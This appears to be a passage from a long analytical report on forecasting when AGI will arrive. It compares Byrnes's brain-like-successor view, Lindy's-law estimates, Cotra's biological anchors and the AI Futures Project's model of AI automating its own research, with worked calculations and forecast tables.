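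Trends in chips would still matter, but they would be little help in predicting when the successor will arrive, since it wouldn't have to wait for bigger data centres. Byrnes expects that when it arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed, so today's investment would help determine how much the successor could do in its first weeks.

The hardware estimate is one of the weakest parts of the forecast. One critic points out that a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a consumer graphics card. The comparison is crude, because the brain may need many synapses to store what a computer stores as one number. But if Byrnes's estimate of training compute is too low by a factor of 1,000, training the successor would take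 as much computing as training GPT-4 did. Large companies would then probably build it first, and outsiders would have a better chance of noticing.

### Would someone have found it already?

An algorithm this powerful would be worth a fortune, and thousands of well-paid people are looking for better ones. Byrnes admits that people seldom take years to make a hugely profitable breakthrough once it becomes possible. He offers some exceptions: wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and perhaps the nuclear chain reaction.

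These are weak examples. Few people were looking for a better suitcase, and nobody was spending billions of dollars on the search. Byrnes notes that chain reactions depended on earlier advances in physics, and he suggests that AI may need some similar insight. That is possible, but then the breakthrough is out of reach until someone has the insight, and we don't know how hard that will be.

He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years despite a million-dollar prize. In 2025 he thought it might have been proved if companies had spent billions on it, as they have on AI, but not necessarily. The next year it was proved by a model that had cost a great deal to develop. This supports his point that an answer can exist for a very long time while capable people fail to find it. But he had added that such answers are often elegant in hindsight, and a proof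 of 17 million lines is a poor example of that.

A better objection, from a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, is that someone will find a bad version of the algorithm first. It might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain, and its developers would probably combine it with language models to get useful results sooner. The method would then be what this report calls an absorbed shift, appearing in the existing trends, perhaps as a steeper slope, well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

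The speed of later improvements then becomes crucial. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen. They range from just under threefold to fourfold a year. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement takes between five and seven years, which would be plenty of warning. Byrnes replies that these rates wouldn't apply to a brain-like system, because the gains in language models come largely from their heavy use of data and computing power. He also thinks that once researchers understand the brain in outline, some 100,000 neuroscience papers will supply the details. That is a reason to expect faster progress only if the papers contain the right details and engineers can pick them out.

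Another commenter argues that evolution keeps a change only if it helps. If the brain's algorithm has, say, 20 important parts, each must have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with half of them should be useful too. One reply is that the steam engine also developed in small steps, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in. Byrnes's own answer is more convincing. Half of the parts could be useful to a fish without making an AI that compares well with Claude. He says a partial copy may well work, but it won't impress anyone until it does something language models can't.

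The same argument does weaken his claim that the algorithm is simple. A small genome limits the algorithm's length, but it could easily encode 20 separate ideas, each of which could take years to discover. The commenter who expects a bad version to come first similarly argues that language models took many years to develop, even though thirty pages could explain their core.

### A shared limit

Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba. One commenter says these match the transformer but don't clearly beat it. He infers that they all face the same bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. If so, a much better algorithm may not exist.

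However, all three are neural networks that learn to predict text. If that way of learning is the bottleneck, changing the network's internal design wouldn't remove it, and Byrnes would expect this result. The comparison suggests that a better transformer won't produce the leap he forecasts, but it is weak evidence about a method with a different data source and training signal.

There is also evidence that small tests can miss large gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations at small scale, these explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that the remaining known innovations added less than another tenfold. That leaves a factor of at least 220 to explain. If some methods are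 better only in large training runs, two designs that perform equally well in a small test may not do so in a large one. This possibility is also a problem for Byrnes, because he expects researchers with toy models to find the new algorithm, and a method that worked well only at large scale would be hard to recognise without a large company's computers.

### After the coding agents

Programming agents improved a lot in the months after the essay, and in February 2026 an interviewer asked Byrnes whether this had changed his mind. Byrnes had not yet installed one, but he believed the reports. He said he had never had a firm view of how far language models would go, but that they could now do more than he would have guessed if pressed.

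Byrnes used to say that language models would "plateau", but he came to think the word was misleading, because they could keep improving at some things, as chess engines do at chess, and never match people at others. He attributed the models' success in programming to the huge amount of code online and the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data and practice tasks, and he warned against expecting the same success in other fields.

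Byrnes still expected the successor to go from obscurity to superintelligence in at most a year or two, and he gave no new date to replace the 5 to 25 years in his essay. Keeping this forecast is mostly consistent, because if the successor builds little on language models, better language models are no reason to expect it sooner. He expects them to help researchers find it only in the way other software tools do. But his surprise at the agents should still raise his p at least slightly.

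It is hard to say by how much, because he made few predictions that the agents could have contradicted. He has since admitted that he finds it tricky to turn the limit he has in mind into predictions about what models will do. He did make two in the interview. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing an unusual programming language and kept it offline, he would use it better than Claude Code would. He also thought a fast language model with no reinforcement learning would still be bad at steering an oddly shaped robot with a joystick after a month of practice.

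### Signs that could come first

Several observations that could be made before a superintelligence existed would favour Byrnes's view. Some would be stronger evidence than others, and some could come earlier.

| Observation | What it would support | Could it come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Language models keep failing to learn and extend a new field over months, such as an offline programming language, while their other scores rise | A limit to imitation | Yes, anyone could start testing now |
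| A small system learns to control unfamiliar robots with a thousandth of the computing and data that its rivals need | A cheaper and more general algorithm | Possibly, since Byrnes thinks an early version might be profitable in robotics |
| A simulation based on one theory of the cortex learns vision, movement and language without redesign | The cortex argument | Perhaps only months ahead, if its makers publish |
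| Networks trained without human text invent a language with grammar and use it to build up knowledge | Learning without imitation | Probably too late, since this is close to the final ability |

The test that could start now would support only half of Byrnes's case, because language models could have a permanent limit even if their successor took 50 years to find and improved slowly. The other signs concern the successor but are easy to mistake for ordinary research. In 2017, for example, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simulated agents that invented signals with recognisable meanings, but this did not lead to superintelligence. Byrnes expects that shortly before superintelligence arrives, the successor will look about as important as a specialised method that wins a few benchmarks and has a few commercial uses. Many methods fit that description at any time, so an observer who raised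 the alarm at each would nearly always be wrong.

The absence of signs is also weak evidence about whether Byrnes is right. Suppose a year with no visible progress in brain-like AI is certain if he is right and 80 per cent likely if he is wrong. Such a year would multiply the odds in his favour by only 1.25, and the multiplier would be closer to one for anyone who thinks brain-like AI is a dead end.

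Evidence against Byrnes's forecast would be easier to find than evidence for it. If methods borrowed from the brain began to improve language models a little each year, the successor to today's models would be arriving gradually and in public, which he says won't happen. If a language model founded a company and grew it to a billion dollars in revenue with no human help, the model would have passed his own test for AGI.

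## Estimating when an unknown paradigm will arrive

Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years for brain-like AI is a guess. Nobody can list the steps that remain before an unknown discovery, so a firmer estimate has to rely on indirect evidence. Scott Alexander uses the time since the last discovery of similar importance. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used how much computing brains do. Alexander's method can produce almost any date, depending on which past discovery he counts from. Cotra's method also has serious faults, but it shows how a trend in computing power can matter under an unknown paradigm.

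### How new is new?

Alexander made his argument in May 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He starts by asking how much of a new paradigm AGI would need, and lists the discoveries behind today's language models. He begins with neural networks in the 1950s, followed by the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers of artificial neurons) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. Two smaller discoveries came later. These were training on people's judgements, which produced chatbots in 2022, and reasoning at length in 2024.

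Alexander treats the list as a family tree. All chatbots share a recent common ancestor, but their only link with many other AI systems is the perceptron of 1967. If AGI won't be a language model, the question is how far back its branch splits from the one that led to Claude. LeCun would put the split after deep learning but before the transformer, since his world models are also deep networks. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning.

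### Lindy's law

Alexander uses Lindy's law to turn the tree into dates. The law is a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will last about t more. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the idea with geysers. If a walker who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that one last erupted ten minutes ago, the walker should expect another eruption fairly soon. If the sign gave the last eruption as 100,000 years ago, arriving in the last hour before the next eruption would be an extraordinary coincidence.

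The exact rule follows from one assumption. Suppose the gap between two discoveries lasts T years in all, and we are at a random moment in it. The share of the gap that has already passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. More than s years remain only if T is greater than t + s, which means that t/T is less than t/(t + s). So

P(no change for s more years) = t / (t + s)

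This gives an 86 per cent chance of an eruption within the hour for the first geyser and a chance of about one in 900 million for the second.

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the formula gives an even chance of another discovery as important within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. Deep learning is now 16 years old, so for a discovery as important as that, the formula gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within a little over five. Alexander's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of a new paradigm within three to five years comes from these two results.

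The formula also gives a 10 per cent chance that nothing as important as the transformer will appear for 81 years. Alexander describes Lindy's law as giving how long a process will continue "on average", but t is the median wait. The average wait is infinite, because the probability of longer waits falls too slowly for it to be finite.

### The choice of starting point

The table applies the same formula to every entry on Alexander's list.

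| Last discovery of the required size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 10% chance of waiting longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Training on people's judgements (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 36 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
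| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | About 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 630 years |

The choice of row affects the result far more than anything else in the calculation. The calculation gives a one-in-four chance of AGI by next summer if it needs only another improvement like reasoning models, but doesn't reach the same chance until about 2049 if AGI needs an idea as basic as the neural network. Lindy's law can't be used to choose the row, because the choice depends on the size of the missing idea, which LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes disagree about.

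The formula also does badly just after a discovery. In 1968, one year after the perceptron, it would have given a 98 per cent chance of another discovery of that size by 2010, but the next one on Alexander's list didn't come until 2010. In 2018, it would have given an 89 per cent chance of another discovery as big as the transformer by now. These failures don't refute the formula, because it applies to random moments and these were at the very start of a gap. But at random moments its average record will be good however long the gaps are, because half of the moments in any gap fall in its second half, when less time remains than has already passed. A good average record therefore isn't evidence about AI.

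The earlier entries on Alexander's list can also inform the estimate. Neural networks appeared around 1955, and the perceptron, deep learning and the transformer followed in the 71 years since, which is about one large discovery every 24 years. If such discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of another is 12 per cent within three years and 32 per cent within nine. Counting only the years since 2017 gives much higher chances of 25 and 50 per cent.

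Alexander would object that the rate isn't steady. He grants that discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but argues that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually cancel out. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate, and AI systems will soon contribute too, so he expects the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's law implies. This is reasonable if the new researchers are looking for new paradigms. But most of the money funds work on language models, and Sutton has said that it's hard to get funding for fundamental research. Alexander himself expects leading companies to avoid new paradigms as long as scaling keeps working.

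In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he also uses Lindy's law to argue that progress will continue. He dates the present trend from 2019 and gives it a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years. The same formula gives an 18 per cent chance of an advance comparable to the transformer in that time. The two essays sound different mainly because one emphasises the median and the other the 25th percentile. The median dates are 2033 for the end of the trend and 2035 for the next such advance.

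### From a discovery to AGI

A new paradigm is not yet AGI. Someone has to develop it, and it may turn out to need further discoveries. Let L be the lag in years between the discovery and AGI, and q the chance that the discovery is enough. To produce AGI within w years, the discovery has to come in the first w − L of them:

P(AGI within w years) = q × (w − L) / (t + w − L)

The table shows the results for a ten-year window.

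| Lag | Transformer-sized, certainly enough | Transformer-sized, even chance of being enough | Deep-learning-sized, certainly enough | Deep-learning-sized, even chance of being enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 26% | 38% | 19% |
| 2 years | 47% | 24% | 33% | 17% |
| 5 years | 36% | 18% | 24% | 12% |
| 8 years | 18% | 9% | 11% | 6% |

These are estimates of G, the chance of AGI by a given date if the present approach fails. Adding a five-year lag and an even chance of needing a second discovery cuts the estimate for a transformer-sized discovery from 53 to 18 per cent. It also moves the date at which the chance of AGI reaches one in four from 2029 to 2040. The even-chance columns are slightly too low, because a second discovery could still come in time. On these assumptions, AGI could still arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s even if it needs a new paradigm, as Alexander concludes,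 but this is much less likely than his three-to-five-year figure implies.

His best argument is that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and wouldn't have to do that again. A company that discovered a new paradigm in 2030 could immediately give it enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain. At the recent growth rate of four- to sixfold a year, computing power increases by a factor of between 1,000 and 8,000 in five years. A new method that runs on the same chips could have that whole increase on the first day.

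But scaling was only part of the progress in those five years. Alexander also lists a 2022 discovery, the training on people's judgements that turned a text predictor into a chatbot. ChatGPT wasn't AGI, so the lag between the transformer and AGI is already nine years and growing. A new method may also face a shortage of data, as LeCun's does with recordings of robots' actions.

In an online debate in late 2025, a sceptic argued that a new idea was extremely unlikely to lead to AGI within seven years. Language models had already had seven years, and most people who expected them to become AGI thought they needed another two to seven. LeCun had said in 2024 that his own programme would take at least a decade and probably much more. The sceptic's opponent replied that none of this justified a probability below 10 per cent. The opponent thought 50-50 was a better starting point, because abilities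 that nobody knew how to approach had become routine within seven years.

The opponent was right that a few examples can't justify such confidence. It is also unclear when a paradigm should count as discovered. Researchers had backpropagation, the procedure that still trains nearly all neural networks, about four decades before the image-recognition success that began the deep learning boom. Alexander dates deep learning from 2010, so he counts those decades as part of the wait for a discovery, while someone who dated it from backpropagation would count them as lag. The same problem applies to the next paradigm. If the JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022, proves to be the right idea, the discovery has already happened and only the lag remains.

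### Would progress continue at the same rate?

Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on when a new paradigm will arrive. He thinks that if language models stop improving, leading companies will spend a few months trying the alternatives "they already have lying around", and one of these will let scaling continue. The successor would then start where language models stopped and progress "at the same rate". If he is right, a forecaster could extend today's trends without knowing which paradigm will continue them.

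The claim about the starting point is almost true by definition if the trend includes only the best system at each date. A new method doesn't appear on such a chart until it beats the old one, however long it spent catching up. Alexander could therefore be right even if a new approach does worse at first, as Sutton's colleague Javed expects. Neither the chart nor the definition shows how fast progress will be once the new method is ahead.

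One reason to expect a similar rate of progress is that growth in computing power drives much of it, and a new method wouldn't stop that growth. But methods differ in how much they gain from more computing power. Byrnes points out that in the 2020 paper on scaling laws, transformers and an older type of network called the LSTM follow different curves. The new paradigm's curve could be steeper or flatter than today's, and so far the only reason to assume the same slope is that it is the simplest guess.

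The record for aircraft speed, another of Alexander's examples, partly supports his claim. Propellers gave way to jets, and each new technology took over when the last neared its limit. Then progress stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody wanted to pay for the next step. AI companies will probably have the motive to continue, but they might not find a method that works. If the best models stopped improving for two years while computing power kept growing, Alexander's "few months of confusion" would be wrong, and so would forecasts that assume the trend will continue through a change of paradigm.

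### Measuring AI against the brain

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) bases its forecast on computing power, which forecasters can measure, rather than on the timing of past discoveries. Cotra estimates how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and then when a developer will be able to afford that much.

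She starts with the brain, which she thinks does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Because engineers' designs may be less efficient than nature's, she assumes that the AI would need ten times as many. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's review of the report, notes that a Japanese supercomputer could already do 10¹⁷, so the difficulty lay in training such a system, not in running it. For neural networks, Cotra estimates the training cost as

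training operations = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the AI performs per second of experience, about 10¹⁶. P is the number of adjustable weights in the network, which she puts at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the connections in a brain. K and α describe how training data grows with the size of the network. H, the "effective horizon", is how much experience the AI needs before its performance can be judged.

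The estimate depends heavily on the horizon, or how long a system waits for feedback. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that runs a company may wait years. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, so her median estimates range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. Even the lowest is equivalent to about 30 million years of experience, since 10³¹ operations at 10¹⁶ a second take 10¹⁵ seconds.

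Short, medium and long horizons give her three of the six estimates that she calls anchors. The others use different biological quantities:

- The genome anchor assumes that the AI needs about as many weights as the human genome has bytes.
- The lifetime anchor uses the computing that one brain does while a person grows up.
- The evolution anchor uses the computing done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries.

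According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra spread 90 per cent of her probability across the anchors and kept the other 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected the price of computing, developers' spending and improvements in algorithms. From these, she estimated a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

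### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this could not work. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that the brain did 10¹³ operations a second and expected machines to match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AGI did not follow.

Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Only the first has a graph that anyone can extend. He compares estimating the date from computing power to estimating it from electrical power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have expected AGI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently.

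Yudkowsky also tests the method on the past. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a task every two to three years. At that rate, someone using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go a decade later, with only 8 to 16 times the computing AlphaGo used. Yudkowsky finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers could barely train a network with many layers. He has a good point, because a new method sometimes makes possible something the old one couldn't do with any practical amount of computing, and a steady rate of improvement doesn't describe that kind of change.

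His objection favours an earlier date. He expects that, as knowledge accumulates, people will find a method before the 2050s that needs less compute than the one whose compute needs Cotra estimated.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a limit for a prediction. Cotra had considered new paradigms, and reasoned that by the time developers can afford one route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. An unknown paradigm affects the date only if it produces transformative AI first, so discovering one should make AI arrive earlier than her estimate. She thought her model's probability might be too high for dates as close as 2025, because developers would have little time to prepare data and tests, and too low for 2075, because researchers would probably have found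 an entirely different route by then.

The cost of training a giant language model sets an upper limit on when AGI arrives only if such a model can become AGI. Yudkowsky doubted that it could. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's exact design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, however large it was. Karnofsky thought a slightly modified design would probably succeed if developers had enough computing power and decades to improve it. They disagree about p, the chance that the present approach is enough. LeCun and Byrnes put p close to zero, so on their views the training cost sets no limit on when AGI arrives.

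The evolution anchor, by contrast, connects the price of computing to AGI without assuming that language models or any other present design can become AGI. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, so people, who can also use insight, should need no more computing than evolution did. Karnofsky says this anchor alone implies about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century. It is a very loose upper limit, and it depends on researchers being able to simulate whatever mattered in evolution.

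Karnofsky also responded to the point about 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on electricity seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power and had begun to match insects at about the power an insect uses. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions, and nobody has shown that power does. This is a fair reply for neural networks, whose results improve with more computation, but that an undiscovered paradigm would improve the same way is only a reasonable expectation.

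### What happened to the forecast

Alexander checked Cotra's inputs in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He relied on a review by John Crox, who compared her forecast and a later version by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The forecast growth in "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) was 3.6-fold a year, but the actual growth was 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold growth.

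Cotra was fairly accurate about spending and the price of chips. Her main error was about algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had predicted. She had based that prediction largely on one paper about image recognition, and had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

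Alexander concludes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". That is too strong, since the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 this year for a demanding version of AGI. He is more careful about Yudkowsky, noting that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared but that Yudkowsky was right that progress would be faster than Cotra thought. This is good evidence that forecasters can measure progress in effective compute while the method stays broadly the same, but it doesn't test what happens when the method changes.

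Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's data. Computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms supplied the other factor of three. A new paradigm that runs on the same chips would benefit from the growth in computing power, but it might benefit little from the growth in efficiency, because researchers found many of those improvements for language models. Extending the full 10.7-fold trend through a change of paradigm therefore assumes much more than extending the 3.6-fold trend.

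### A lifetime of computing for $200,000

The lifetime anchor is closest to Byrnes's forecast, since he expects an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as a person. A commenter on his essay put a human lifetime's computing at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The commenter estimated that training a system with that much computing cost about $200,000 at the time and would cost about $30,000 five years later.

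The first figure, $200,000, is plausible but somewhat low. At Cotra's 10¹⁵ operations a second, 3 × 10²³ operations are about ten years of brain activity, so a 30-year-old's brain would have used three times as many. An H100 chip would need about 83,000 hours at full speed to perform 3 × 10²³ operations, so $200,000 works out to $2.40 an hour. Chips run well below full speed in real training, so the cost could easily be two or three times higher. The forecast of $30,000 implies that the price halves every 22 months.

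Computing on this scale isn't enough by itself. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the result was nowhere near AGI. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much. So Yudkowsky is right that we can't predict much about what a particular method will achieve from the fact that it matches the brain's computing.

As the price falls, more researchers can try something else, and they can try more often. A laboratory with $10 million could pay for 50 lifetime-scale runs at the commenter's present price and about 330 at the price expected in five years. Most of these runs might test bad ideas, but if a new method shows its strengths only at that scale, researchers who can afford hundreds of runs are much more likely to find it than researchers who can afford one. The commenter thought considerations like this alone couldn't justify much more than a 25 per cent chance of AGI within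 ten years, though progress in language models could raise it.

### How a trend can matter without a named successor

Suppose a forecaster does not know what the new paradigm will be or how much computing it will need, and treats each factor of ten from 10²² to 10³² operations as equally likely. If developers can now afford 10²⁷ operations, there is a 50 per cent chance that they already have enough computing. If the amount they can afford grows 3.6-fold a year for five years, it rises by a factor of about 600, or 2.8 factors of ten, and the chance increases to 78 per cent.

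Enough computing is useless without the right ideas. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that researchers will have those in time, whatever happens to computing. Then

G without further growth in computing: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

G with five years of growth: 0.3 × 0.78 ≈ 0.23

In this illustrative example, the rise in G adds more than seven percentage points to the total chance of AGI for a firm sceptic with p at 0.1. Faster progress in language models, which raised F by 0.2 in the earlier example, added only two. A sceptic can therefore ignore many new models but still has good reason to follow chip prices.

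The effect disappears if the required compute is already known to be affordable. On Byrnes's estimate, developers have had enough compute for years and lack only the idea. Cotra reduced the probability of such low estimates, partly because someone might already have succeeded if so little compute were needed. But the failures so far are weak evidence against low estimates, since nearly all the large training runs used methods that Byrnes thinks are wrong.

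Alexander's and Cotra's methods also respond differently if nothing new appears. By Lindy's law, the median date for another advance like the transformer is now 2035. If none has come by 2030, the gap will be 13 years and the median will move to 2043, so each year without one delays the median date by two years. In the computing model, four more years of cheaper chips would make more of the possible successors affordable, so the chance of a discovery in the following year could rise. Under Lindy's law, the delay is a sign that such discoveries are rare. That makes it the better guide if ideas are scarce, while the price of computing is better if researchers have plenty of ideas but can't afford to test them at full size.

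## Forecasts in which today's AI builds its successor

Forecasts based on Lindy's law and Cotra's model both assume that people will do the searching for a new paradigm. But AI companies already use language models for much of their programming, and if the models learn to do the rest of AI research, they could find the paradigm that replaces them. Progress in language models would then be relevant to forecasting AGI even for someone who is certain that no language model will ever be AGI. In the two-branch forecast, that progress would raise G, the chance of AGI from something other than a language model.

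The Lindy formula gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Nine years after the transformer, the chance of another discovery as important within five years is 5/14, or 36 per cent. If AI doubled the pace of the search, five years would count as ten, and the chance would be 10/19, or 53 per cent. At five times the pace, it would be 74 per cent. These figures assume that AI speeds up the search for new ideas, and there is much less evidence for that than for AI speeding up programming.

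### From coding to research judgement

The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, examines this possibility in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and divides the process into three stages.

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder", which could replace a leading company's whole programming staff.
2. AI automates "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", whose taste matches that of the best person in the field and which makes the company's human researchers unnecessary.
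3. AI improves itself without them, until it reaches superintelligence or progress slows down.

To date the first stage, the group extended METR's trend in time horizons for software tasks. In the simplest version the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, so that

months until an automated coder = d × log₂(H / h)

where h is the present horizon, H the horizon an automated coder would need and d the doubling time in months. Nobody knows H. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether a month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The table starts from the horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR reported in May 2026 and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

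| Horizon needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | April 2028 | January 2029 |
| 1 year | June 2029 | August 2030 |
| 3 years | January 2030 | May 2031 |
| 100 years | September 2031 | September 2033 |

Changing the estimate of H by a factor of 1,200 moves the forecast date by less than five years, because exponential growth makes up the difference so quickly. Whether the growth continues matters far more.

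The full model adjusts the trend in three ways. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay the date. AI may speed up the research that produces better AI, which would bring the date forward. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the last. The forecasters favour this third assumption because they expect AI to outperform people eventually at tasks of any length, and a horizon that only doubles at a fixed rate would never reach that point. When Kokotajlo removed the assumption in December 2025, his date for the automated coder became five years later, 2034.

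Research taste gets its own stage because faster coding speeds up only part of the work. Suppose researchers spend 40 per cent of their time coding and the rest deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. If AI makes coding 20 times faster, the whole job still takes 62 per cent as long as before, so research goes only 1.6 times as fast. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which is especially valuable when a company doesn't have enough chips to test all its ideas.

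Whether progress speeds up or slows down in the third stage depends on b, the ratio of each doubling time for AI's contribution to research to the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and b is 0.7, five doublings take 2.8 years. The formula then implies infinitely many doublings within 3.3 years, so some physical limit has to end the process. If b is 1.2, five doublings take more than seven years. When only taste improved, with no extra computing power, the December model's median b was about 1.2, and b was below 1 in 38 per cent of simulations. An explosive third stage was therefore a serious possibility in that model but not its central forecast.

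### Where a new paradigm would enter

The model has no step for discovering a new paradigm. Like Cotra's model, it tracks effective compute, which counts new ideas only as growth in software efficiency. Kokotajlo asked whether new paradigms should instead have some chance each year of changing the slope, but the group left the question open.

In the commentary that accompanies the model, Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of language models, but he takes two seriously, that the models can't learn continually and that they need far more data than people do. He suspects that AI could automate research without overcoming either limit, because companies could give models huge files of notes, update their weights regularly and pool the experience of every deployed copy. He would expect paradigm shifts that overcome such limits to come soon after research had sped up.

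This requires less of language models than AGI does, but still a lot. The METR trend has to continue until coding is automated, and research taste has to keep improving as effective compute grows. If taste levelled off before AI could find a new approach, as Byrnes's ceiling on imitation would suggest, the second stage might never end. The forecasting model also omits the possibility, which Byrnes raises, that a small group of outsiders builds the successor while the large companies are still automating their coding.

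### A year of revisions

The forecasters have changed their dates several times since then.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Eli Lifland) | Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automatic |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons |
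| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | Little change, but new ways to set the requirement |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the forecasters) | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The December model had put coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model. Most of that delay came from correcting the earlier model's failure to account properly for ideas getting harder to find. In April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, more because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him than because of any measurement. Assuming simple exponential growth, that second change brings the forecast forward by about six months.

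By August the AI Futures Project no longer regarded task length as the best guide, because it was unclear what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. It now preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift required for an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

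But nobody has measured the present uplift well. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought selection had biased that result downwards. Changing only the starting uplift from 4 to 1.1 moves the forecast from September 2027 to October 2029. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations of task length, coding uplift and company revenue all gave him nearly the same date, but he had guessed the inputs to all three. The group concedes that it may have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views.

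The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to infer that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4 per cent in even their most aggressive forecast. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

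One of their methods keeps only the simulated histories that match the new estimate, and these give a median of February 2027. This is an unreliable way to use a model that has just failed, because it depends on the few histories in which something unlikely happened. Their simpler extrapolations, which range from July 2027 to mid-2028, don't have this problem. Still, METR's report was the largest influence on the new dates, so any error in METR's estimate would carry over to them.

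### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far at how a leading company uses AI to build AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing benchmark results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

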